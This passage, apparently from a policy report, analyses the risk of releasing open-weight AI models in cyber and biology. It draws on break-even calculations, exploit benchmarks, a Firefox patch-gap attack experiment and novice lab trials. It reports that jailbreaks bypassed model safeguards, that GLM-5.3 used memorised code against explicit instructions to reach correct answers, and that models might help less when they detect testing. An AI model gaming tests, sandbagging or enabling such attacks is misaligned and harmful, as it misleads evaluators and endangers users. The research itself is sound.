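| Cyber, slow patching | 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.14 |
| Biology, strong screening | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 1.06 |
| Biology, weak screening | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 0.56 |

A model with a capability of 1 is worth releasing in the fast-patching case, where the benefits are 2.49 and the harm is 0.99, but not in biology with weak screening, where the benefits are 1.10 and the harm is 3.39.

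The two middle rows of the table show that this gap comes from the state of the defenses, not from the domain itself. If organizations install patches slowly, so that the defense weight is only 0.5, the break-even level in cyber falls to about 1.1. If strict screening of DNA orders and similar controls stop most amateurs, the level in biology rises to about 1.06. A country with slow patching and good biosecurity could have almost the same break-even level in both domains.

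In this example, screening also raises the break-even level more than better treatment would. Reducing the opportunistic weight in biology from 3 to 0.6 raises the level from 0.56 to 1.06. Raising the defense weight from 0.2 to 3, which would make biological defense as productive as fast patching, raises it only to 0.81. This is because harm grows with the square of capability, so a multiplier on harm soon matters more than a multiplier on defense.

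The squared term is a guess, and the result for cyber depends on it. If harm grew only in proportion to c, cyber with fast patching would have no break-even level, because each unit of capability would prevent more harm (1.49) than it caused (0.99). Biology with weak screening would still have one, at about 0.30. Garfinkel and Dafoe's analysis of bug-hunting suggests that attackers could gain first and defenders later. Release could then become harmful at one level of capability and beneficial again at a higher one, which these simple curves rule out.

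The zero rate for opportunists is also doubtful. Amateurs cannot steal weights from a laboratory, but they can download whatever a rival publishes, and AISI found in July 2026 that leading open models trailed closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months. If amateurs found substitutes as quickly as defenders do, at 0.70 a year, biology's break-even level would rise from 0.56 to 0.76. Every open release therefore makes the next one look safer, which is the weakness of marginal risk that Bengio and colleagues describe. A developer who expects rivals to publish will calculate a higher threshold than one who expects them to hold back.

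A developer usually has to publish both abilities in one set of weights. Adding the fast-patching cyber case to the weak-screening biology case, and counting the other benefits once, gives 1 + 1.59c = 4.37c², so the break-even level of c is about 0.69. This is slightly higher than for biology alone, because the gains to software defenders offset some of the biological harm, but about a third of the level for cyber alone. If the developer could reliably remove the dangerous biological knowledge, the level would go back up to 2.0. On these numbers, this would help far more than any improvement in patching.

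### Whether defenders can use a head start

A defender-first window is useful only if the selected defenders deploy protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Let defenders finish at a rate of μ per year, attackers find a substitute at λ_S, and the window last τ years. Commey derives the chance that the defenders succeed first:

μ / (μ + λ_S) · (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S) · τ))

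The fraction is the chance that defenders finish first when there is no deadline. The expression in brackets is the chance that at least one side finishes before the window closes.

Suppose attackers find substitutes at a rate of 2 a year, or after six months on average, and the window also lasts six months. Defenders who deploy at a rate of 4 a year, taking three months on average, succeed first about 63 percent of the time. Defenders who deploy at a rate of 0.2 a year, taking five years on average, succeed first about 6 percent of the time. Extending the window to a year would raise these chances only to 66 and 8 percent, and even an unlimited window would raise them only to 67 and 9 percent. Slow defenders would therefore gain more from faster deployment or slower attackers than from a longer window.

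A rate of 4 may be plausible for well-run software, and a rate near 0.2 for fitting air filters across a country's buildings. But the speed depends on the defense as well as the domain. A few dozen DNA companies might improve their screening in months, so a window could be useful in biology for that purpose, even though it would not be useful for developing vaccines.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) models the cyber race in more detail. Each side moves through a series of steps in weekly rounds. The attacker has to find a flaw and build an exploit, or work backward from a published patch. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. An AI model's capability determines the chance of completing each step in a given week. A panel of five simulated security experts, all run on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, estimated these chances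 after studying benchmark results.

On the panel's figures, an attacker using Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic made in 2026, would need an average of about seven weeks to find a flaw and build an exploit, while a defender with the same model would need about ten weeks to ship a patch. If the attacker had only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, building the exploit would take nearly twelve weeks, so the defender would usually ship first. This is why equal access does so little for defenders in Landolt and colleagues' results. When both sides moved from GPT-4o, a much weaker model, to Mythos Preview, attack frequency rose from 0.27 to 0.34 on the scale they use, while the defender's welfare hardly changed. For the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the best head start for defenders was 24 weeks, which reduced attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave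 selected partners a head start of this kind through early access to Mythos Preview.

The 168-day length is less certain than the advantage of having some window. Landolt and colleagues could not measure what delay costs the developer, so they chose a value within the range where the best window is neither zero nor the maximum. With one vulnerability instead of two, the best window is 84 days. When they varied the panel's estimates, some window was best in 80 to 95 percent of the trials for each pair of successive models. But they also assume that attackers stay one generation behind until the public release. At a substitution rate of 2 a year, attackers would have about a 60 percent chance of finding an equivalent before the 168 days were over.

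Their data also provide a check on the deployment rate of 4 a year. Landolt and colleagues use an industry figure of about 63 days for the average time to remediate a flaw in the software sector, counted from when a patch ships. Adding the ten weeks needed to produce the patch gives about 134 days, or a rate of 2.7 a year. The chance of success in the six-month window then falls from 63 to about 52 percent. Even 52 percent may be too high, because they treat the 63-day average as the time by which every user has installed the patch, although many users take longer than the average.

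Commey's formula leaves out several ways for a window to fail. The chosen defenders may protect only part of the software that attackers can reach, their fixes may not work, or someone may leak the model. The formula also omits the possibility that a published patch helps attackers, which Landolt and colleagues include.

### What the calculation takes as given

The most important omission for biology is a way to value a catastrophe. Commey leaves the analyst to supply a figure for rare, irreversible losses, then ranks policies using it. The ranking will tend to favor release if that figure is small and will always favor control if it is large enough.

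*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) tries to estimate the harm from AI that makes many more science graduates capable of producing a virus and also helps them plan an attack. Righetti estimates that, without further safeguards, such AI would raise the yearly chance of a lone attacker starting an epidemic from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent. Expected deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, and he values the 12,000 additional deaths at about $100 billion. Six experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed his work, and their combined median increase was about half as large, from 2,000 to 8,000 deaths a year.

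The estimate of 14,000 deaths is very uncertain. Righetti's 90 percent range runs from 1,200 to 305,000, which includes Greenblatt's guess of 100,000. Scaling the harm in the weak-screening biology example by the same proportions moves its break-even level from 0.56 to about 2.0 at the mild end and 0.12 at the severe end. At the mild end, biology's level is no lower than the level for cyber with fast patching. So the example supports a lower threshold for biology on central assumptions, but the range of reasonable disagreement about the size of the danger is larger than the gap between the domains. Righetti also counts only epidemics started by individuals or very small groups, which leaves out states and other kinds of weapons.

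The discount rate also favors release more than it may seem to. At 0.35 a year, harm ten years after publication counts for only 3 percent as much as the same harm today. That may be acceptable for software flaws, which users will mostly have patched by then, but it is hard to defend for a pandemic made possible by weights that people can still download, unless the analyst adds the missing loss to the irreversibility cost. Commey also assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently, whereas a major leak or a rival's open release would give them all a substitute at once.

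A single irreversibility cost also leaves out what a developer could learn by waiting. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models a new technology that may turn out to be disastrous. Each sector of the economy can adopt it but may be unable to give it up later. In the model, gradual adoption is best because people become more confident in the technology as time passes without a disaster. A sector should adopt once the damage it could suffer is below a threshold, which rises as confidence grows. The threshold is lower when adoption is harder to reverse, and publishing weights is almost irreversible.

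Their rule for updating beliefs also suggests that waiting reveals more about cyber risk than about biological risk. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a technology is disastrous. If a disaster would take a year to appear on average, five years without one reduce that chance to less than 0.1 percent. If it would take ten years on average, five years without one reduce the chance only to 6.3 percent. Cyberattacks are frequent enough for a short wait to be informative, but several years without an engineered pandemic would be little evidence of whether a model had made one more likely.

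Acemoglu and Lensman also find that one rule for all sectors generally does not produce the best outcome. When regulators cannot set separate rules, prohibiting the technology in the sectors where it could do the most harm may still help, until the risk is low enough. A regulator can do this with a hosted model by blocking biological uses. With published weights, the developer would have to remove the biological capability before release.

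## Controlled tests of open-weight models in cyber attack

The break-even calculation depends on how much capability a release adds for attackers and how long they would otherwise have waited for it. In cyber, evaluators can partly measure both by giving a model a task with a checkable result, such as breaking into a simulated network, and recording how far it gets without human help. During 2026, several government institutes and private groups ran such tests on the same few Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek V4-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

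### How far open models trail closed ones

The lag of four to seven months that AISI reported in July 2026 comes from two sets of tests. One set has 70 short tasks, each requiring a particular skill such as cryptography or reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates). AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen are within reach of someone like a data analyst who knows little about security, 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the strongest cyber models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

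The other set uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with vulnerabilities built into them. AISI's main example is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older, while V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old Claude model that had not been at the frontier of cyber capability. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it has fewer ranges, and because a model may stall when it can't keep a long plan together, even if it has the necessary hacking skill. In AISI's earlier tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

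Open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, one full-length run on the range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both solved every time, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM cost $6.12. An attacker could buy about 70 runs of V4-Pro for the price of one run of Opus, which would partly make up for a lower success rate. Repeated runs would not help, however, if the model got stuck at the same step every time.

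Kimi K3 narrowed the gap in July. AISI tested it together with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of the 32 on average. GLM-5.2 had reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven. AISI and CAISI concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

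GLM-5.3 followed in August. The security firm Irregular gave it 13 attack scenarios drawn from real incidents, in which the model had to choose a route, coordinate steps that depended on each other, and recover from failures. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular had seen the same progression in closed models, starting eight months earlier with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

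The frontier advances unevenly, so a single figure can't fully describe how far open models lag behind it. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index and found that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was around seven months ahead of the trend. AISI warned in July that its estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat that jump. Epoch AI also found that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January on general capability, which includes much besides hacking.

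These lags are much shorter than the waits in Commey's baseline. A wait of four to seven months corresponds to a substitution rate of about 1.7 to 3 a year, whereas Commey assumes 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and almost zero for opportunists. An open-weight substitute becomes available to both groups at the same time, provided they can pay for the computing. In cyber, then, withholding one model delays attackers by months, and only while competing companies' models are less capable.

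### Building a working exploit

Many disagreements about how dangerous these models are concern a single skill, building exploits. An exploit is a program that uses a flaw in software to make it do what the attacker wants. Finding a flaw is often easier than exploiting it, because modern software has protections that turn most errors into harmless crashes.

The evaluators usually test models with ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. The score is the share of 16 milestones it reaches, from triggering a crash to running any code the attacker chooses.

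Japan's AI Safety Institute ran the same test on GLM-5.3 and published the results on October 30, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). The scores from the American and Japanese evaluators are close enough to give a consistent ranking:

| Model | Weights | CAISI, alone or with AISI | Japanese institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 21–24% | 21% |
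| Kimi K3 | Open | 32% | not in the test |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 38% | 33% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Closed | 57% | not in the test |
| GLM-5.3 | Open | about 61% | 52% |

CAISI's figure for GLM-5.3 is higher partly because CAISI took the best of three attempts at each flaw, while the Japanese institute allowed one. Z.ai's own figure of 54 percent is between the two figures.

The change was sharper at the top of the scale, where a model runs code of its choice, than in the averages. Kimi K3 never reached this level, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. GLM-5.3, released a few weeks after Kimi K3, reached it on seven in the Japanese test, and on an eighth it gained control over which instruction the program would execute next. GLM-5.2 had done neither on any flaw, and Opus 4.8 had reached the top level on one. Testing GLM-5.3 on all 41 flaws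 took about 74 hours and cost $679, or roughly $17 per flaw.

In the Japanese institute's first run, GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 points out of 16, far below the 2.80 of its predecessor, GLM-5.2. Had the evaluators stopped there, they would have reported that the new model was less capable. But they found in the logs that it had never submitted anything to the grading tool on 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings that govern how the test software handles the model's reasoning, including whether it sends earlier reasoning back to the model. GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34 and GLM-5.2's to 3.37. Because the evaluators changed all three settings together, they don't know which one mattered. A release threshold that depends on test scores has to allow for this kind of mistake, since an error in the set-up will lead testers to underestimate a model more often than to overestimate it.

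Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model, like Mythos Preview, is strong at building complete exploits without human help. Anthropic had limited the release of Mythos Preview in April because of that ability, and an openly downloadable model with the same kind of skill appeared about four months later.

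Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, since evidence that a cheap open rival is dangerous supports the mandatory testing that Amodei asked for in July. But the government figures support the same conclusion, and Fasano and colleagues also quote CAISI's judgment of September 17 that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model. It is also not obvious that Anthropic gains by telling customers that a free model now has the skill that distinguished its own model in April.

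By then Anthropic had a newer closed model, Mythos 5, which only vetted organizations can use. The journalists Baptista and Chen reported Z.ai's comparison of it with GLM-5.3. On CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in code and confirming that they are real, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent and Mythos 5 scored 83.8. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0. In a six-hour test of attack development, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. The open model therefore did not measurably lag at finding flaws, but it lagged considerably at exploiting them. This mildly favors defenders, who have to find flaws but can repair many of them without building an attack.

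### Refusals

Whether a model refuses a request depends heavily on how the user describes the work. CAISI sent GLM-5.2 30 requests that each stated a malicious or unauthorized purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. CAISI then gave it ten exploit-building tasks from ExploitBench that stated no malicious purpose, and it refused none of them.

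Other evaluators also found that the models' safeguards did little to prevent cyber attack tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks in the joint assessment. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's short tasks, and the evaluators repeated the request. GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 scenarios. Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques between 64 and 100 percent of the time, depending on the test, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison with Claude deserves some caution because Anthropic was testing its own product against a competitor's, but the GLM-5.3 figures are consistent with the other evaluators' results.

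Z.ai could train a model to refuse more often, but the task alone would still not show whether the user is an attacker or a security tester. Testers routinely build exploits to prove that a flaw is serious. With open weights, refusals are also the developer's only protection, and anyone who hosts the model can remove them. CAISI therefore calls its results a lower bound on the ease of misuse.

The bypass rates are also relevant to Commey's assumption that removable safeguards deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse. If simple techniques work at least 64 percent of the time, the safeguards stop at most 36 percent of single attempts, and the user can try again at no risk. The 62 percent figure could be right only if many would-be attackers give up at the first refusal or never think of rephrasing the request. For cyber misuse, immediate release with safeguards, which did well in Commey's results,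 is then hard to distinguish from release with almost no safeguards.

### A published fix as a guide for attackers

An experiment at Epoch AI came closest to a real attack. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether an open-weight model could exploit the patch gap. Their target was Firefox, an open-source browser with about 200 million users. The gap exists because its developer, Mozilla, publishes code changes before users receive them in the next release.

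The team designed the experiment to resemble an attack by an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. For each Firefox release, GLM-5.3 had up to 48 hours and only the information that was public on the day of the release. It had to build a web page that would read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything. An attacker who can read files this way can steal saved passwords and the cookies that keep a person logged in to websites.

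GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six Firefox versions that Mozilla released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The attacks required more than working out a flaw from its fix. In one case, the model identified a memory error from an upcoming patch and found a way to exploit it, but Firefox's other protections still blocked access to the file. The model diagnosed crashes, abandoned approaches that failed, and added further stages until the attack worked. No provider's safeguards interrupted it. The researchers described the task as a security exercise, but otherwise did what a real attacker would have done.

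The $1,000 figure is the cost of one more attack after the preparation is complete. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including early trials and building a realistic offline environment. A criminal starting from nothing would have to pay for some of this, though the expense could be spread over many attacks. The six successes were also not fully independent, because the attacks on the most recent versions all combined a flaw from the patch gap with a separate, unpublished one. The team reported the second flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in the October 27 release, so later attacks of this kind should be harder.

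Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although the team spent around $100,000 on those too. Both browsers now ship updates every week, so the release schedule alone cannot explain the difference. Ament and colleagues put little weight on the failure, because better instructions or a stronger model might succeed. They mention Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due in early November. Its early benchmark results suggested it might be better than GLM-5.3 at such work.

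The Chrome result helps in interpreting the benchmark scores. The 41 flaws in ExploitBench come from V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and GLM-5.3 could take control of V8 in several cases when the engine ran on its own. In the complete browser, V8 runs inside a sandbox that isolates it from the rest of the computer. In reporting its own results, the Japanese institute also warns that controlling V8 in a test environment does not mean controlling the browser, let alone the whole machine.

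Closed models can do similar work where no source code is available. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview turned 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches into working exploits. Anthropic also reports that from 21 patches to the core of Windows, whose source is not public, the model built eight complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the system. Ament and colleagues did not test open-weight models on closed software but expect them to improve at attacking it. Anthropic's Firefox figures cannot be compared directly with Epoch AI's, because Anthropic counted successes per patch, while Epoch AI's attacker could pick the most promising of the fixes in a release.

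The experiment exposes an omission in Garfinkel and Dafoe's zero-day model, in which attackers lose the use of every flaw the defender finds. But during the patch gap, attackers can use the defender's fix to locate the flaw. Suppose a project publishes 20 security fixes a week and each takes a week to reach users. Attackers then have about 20 recently revealed flaws available at any moment. If AI helps the project find ten times as many flaws, attackers have about 200, unless the project also delivers fixes ten times faster. Finding flaws faster without delivering fixes faster can therefore leave users worse off for a time, even though each fix eventually protects them.

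Ament and colleagues recommend that software makers shorten the delay by keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship, moving fixes from test versions to the main release sooner, and publishing fixes separately when an attacker could combine the flaws. Weekly updates may still be too slow against an attacker who needs two days. A browser maker can make these changes on its own and send the updates to most users automatically. Owners of other software, who install patches weeks after they arrive, also remain exposed during those weeks.

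Ament and colleagues say they make no claim about how open-weight models affect the overall offense-defense balance. Their design could not have settled that question, because no defender used GLM-5.3 to look for the second flaw before the attack, test whether the fixes revealed too much, or speed up the release.

### From test scores to real attacks

The networks in these tests are easier targets than most well-run companies. According to the UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, the 32-step range has no active defenders or defensive tools. A model isn't penalized for setting off an alert, and the designers made sure the goal can be reached. The attack also begins with the intruder already inside the network. In a real campaign, as Anthropic notes, attackers also have to choose targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Models may be able to help with those steps too, but a high score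 for building exploits doesn't measure that.

Models can score higher on these tests when they remember the code from training. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In roughly 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular reviewed, the model used code it remembered from training. Sometimes the remembered code gave it an early clue, and sometimes it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached. A model that remembers the original program can find a planted flaw by comparing the two versions, but this doesn't work for flaws that were there from the start. In separate tests, Irregular explicitly told the model not to reproduce code from memory, but it repeatedly did so and used the code to get the right answer, according to Pogorelec. Irregular had also seen closed models rely on memorized code. ExploitBench has a related weakness because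 it tests models on publicly known flaws, which their training data may have described.

Tests can also underestimate open models. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models it tested, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Attackers can give a downloaded model better tools, more time and further training, and they can keep trying after an evaluator's budget has run out. Failing a test is therefore weaker evidence of an open model's limits than of a closed model's, because a closed model's developer can restrict what users do with it.

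None of these tests measured uplift in the strict sense, because none compared people who had the model with people who did not. That matters less when the model does nearly all the work, as it did in each Firefox attack after skilled researchers had completed the preparation. It is unclear how many amateurs could repeat that preparation. The threat may come from many people if an attack costs $1,000, but mainly from organized groups if it costs $100,000.

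The largest gap in the evidence is that the evaluators counted steps completed and exploits built, but nobody counted flaws repaired. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can also help people secure their own systems, and the CyberGym score suggests that a small software project could use the model to look for flaws about as well as a vetted organization with Mythos 5. A fairer test would give the same model to an attacking team and a defending team on one network, let the defenders prepare, and record what the attackers could still reach. It would also need to include some machines that their owners cannot patch.

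## Laboratory trials and data-filtering experiments in biology

Evaluators can let a model carry out a complete attack on a simulated network, but they cannot ethically let anyone make and release a dangerous pathogen. Researchers therefore test parts of the work separately. Some studies have people perform related laboratory tasks, and others ask people or models questions about such tasks. The two approaches have produced very different results.

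### A trial with 153 novices

The largest laboratory trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 77 used the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while the other 76 people used the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block hazardous requests. In 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had an equipped laboratory and a goal for each task, but no instructions and nobody to ask. The staff who graded their samples did not know who had used a model.

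On the main measure, four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The difference was not statistically significant.

So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 percent with models and 19 percent without. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models reducing a novice's chances by about three quarters or more than doubling them.

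The secondary results suggest a modest benefit. People with models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was significant in the full group. The clearest difference was in cell culture, where 69 percent succeeded with models and 55 percent without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the cell culture success rates were 80 percent and 63 percent, a significant difference, but this was one of several comparisons and could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them the completion rate was higher in the group with models. When they pooled all the tasks in a statistical analysis after the trial, they estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

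The trial makes a very large effect unlikely for real novices using mid-2025 models, but it is much weaker evidence about the end of 2026. Participants received the newest models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, only in the final weeks. By CAISI's overall measure, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, so an attacker can now download a model that is probably stronger than any the participants had. Hong and colleagues also warn that people will get better at using models, and that software connecting models to laboratory equipment could change the result. They advise against treating their estimate as a worst case.

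The trial was also easier in some ways than an attacker's work would be, because it supplied the laboratory and materials and did not require anyone to combine the tasks into one project. Its success rates are therefore a poor guide to how many people could make a weapon, but they are more useful for comparing people with and without models.

### Models that outscore virologists

Earlier written tests had produced more alarming results. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity group SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, consists of questions about solving problems that come up in virology laboratories. According to *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent and outscored 94 percent of the experts on questions matched to their fields.

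Participants in the laboratory trial could also use o3, which outscored nearly all the virologists, but it did not measurably help novices finish the core tasks.

Scores have risen since, and *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) puts OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 52 percent on the VCT in April 2026. SecureBio tested the model before its release and found that it exceeded every human expert score on the group's question-and-answer tests. The model also did well on tasks that required tools, though those results were less conclusive.

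In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent range 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert score. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

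Only ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without models, and only 47 people with technical training did the programming tasks, usually one each. Still, even the low end of Zhang and colleagues' range is about as high as the top of the laboratory trial's range. The studies used models of roughly the same age, so most of the gap probably comes from the difference between answering questions and doing laboratory work.

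### Why the scores do not carry over

Experts write the questions in tests like the VCT, so each question already contains the relevant observations in the right technical terms. A novice whose experiment has failed may not know which observations matter, and may not notice when a model's answer is wrong. In the trial, models often gave incorrect advice on the task that required the most specialized analysis, and participants with access to models asked for the right materials no more often than those without.

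Some laboratory skill is also hard to convey in words. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model. Participants with access to models could show them photographs of their work, but 40 percent never did. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to think the models were helping them less, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped.

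Novices may also have used the models badly. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. That part of the gap could shrink quickly, since a model that plans the work and prompts the user for photographs would require less skill to use. But in the laboratory trial, people who used models more did not do better in cell culture, which suggests that using the same tools more would not have been enough.

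Anterola and colleagues describe the remaining difficulty with a formula. They divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each one:

P = p₁ · p₂ · … · p₆

Each stage's chance of success assumes that the earlier stages have succeeded. Most tests measure planning and parts of the design work, where the main barrier is information. Later stages depend more on materials and practical skill, and they have no agreed test.

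A model that scores high on planning tests can add meaningful risk even when the other stages remain difficult, though the formula limits how much. Suppose a model raises the chance of success at the planning stage from one half to certainty, and the other five stages together succeed one time in a thousand. The total chance doubles from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000, and further improvement in planning cannot raise it any more. The total is still small, but the expected deaths from each attempt also double, which matters a great deal when a single success could start a pandemic. Anterola and colleagues add that some stages offer several routes. If an attacker has two independent routes with a 10 percent chance each, the chance that at least one works is 19 percent. They also expect laboratory automation and specialized design software to weaken the practical barriers.

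Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to testing the whole chain, although they grade written plans that nobody carries out. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 improved the scores of participants' written protocols by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set as a warning level. Evaluators then judged Opus 4.6 to be slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and had no confidence intervals, so the apparent rise and fall may not be real. A model might also give less help if it detects that it is being tested.

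Biology therefore has no equivalent of the 32-step cyber range. Anterola and colleagues propose a numerical threshold for cyber but conclude that the evidence is too thin to set one for biology. They can also check their cyber estimates against incident records, whereas sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that the biology estimates rest on expert judgment. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Developers of open-weight models face the same uncertainty but cannot rely on most of those safeguards.

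### What evaluators know about open models

Public testing of open-weight models in biology has mostly measured refusals. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a private set of sensitive biological questions. The model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models CAISI tested, but it answered fewer than other Chinese models. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but did not check whether the answers were correct. The result is therefore evidence that the model's safeguards are weak, but does not show whether it has dangerous skill.

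SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* compares 52 models from ten developers on 542 prompts written by experts. A well-designed public model should refuse 398 of the prompts and answer the other 144, which concern harmless biology. The most cautious closed model refused almost all the dangerous prompts, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. Caution made models only slightly less useful, since almost every model answered almost every harmless question and the lowest scorer answered 75 percent.

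While SecureBio was finishing the same tests, Google added new blocking to the service through which customers use its closed model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The model's refusals of dangerous prompts rose by almost 30 percent, and it answered as many harmless questions as before. Z.ai could not add such blocking to downloaded copies of GLM-5.2, and users can remove the refusals already built into them. For open-weight models, refusal rates therefore matter less than the knowledge the model contains.

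That makes it important to know how far open models trail closed ones in biology, but the public evidence is much weaker than in cyber. AISI's estimate of a four- to seven-month lag applies only to cyber tasks. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 implies a lag of about four months in cyber and six months overall, but gives no separate figure for biology. CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI concentrated on cyber. SecureBio says that closed models lead by around four months, but doesn't make clear whether this refers to biology.

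Indirect evidence suggests that open-weight models lag only a short time behind closed ones in biology. On a set of olympiad-level problems in physics, chemistry and biology, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 74.5 percent and three leading American models at 79 to 83 percent. OpenAI's gpt-oss came very close to the company's best closed model on a test of practical biology. Neither result measures how much a model helps in a laboratory. SecureBio now publishes an index that combines its biology tests in the same way as Epoch AI's general index, which should make a proper estimate of the lag possible.

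If the lag in biology is also only a few months, withholding a single closed model will delay amateurs by about that long, provided the next open models contain the same knowledge. The developers of those open models have some choice about whether to include it.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Data filtering removes hazardous material before a model trains on it, so the model would have to learn that material from the beginning. Refusal training, by contrast, leaves the knowledge in the weights.

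In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested data filtering by training several language models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on all the data. For the others, software first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, which cut 8.4 percent of the main training set and 9.4 percent of a smaller set used at the end of training. A milder version passed the flagged documents in that smaller set to a second program, which kept those it judged harmless. The filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing needed for training.

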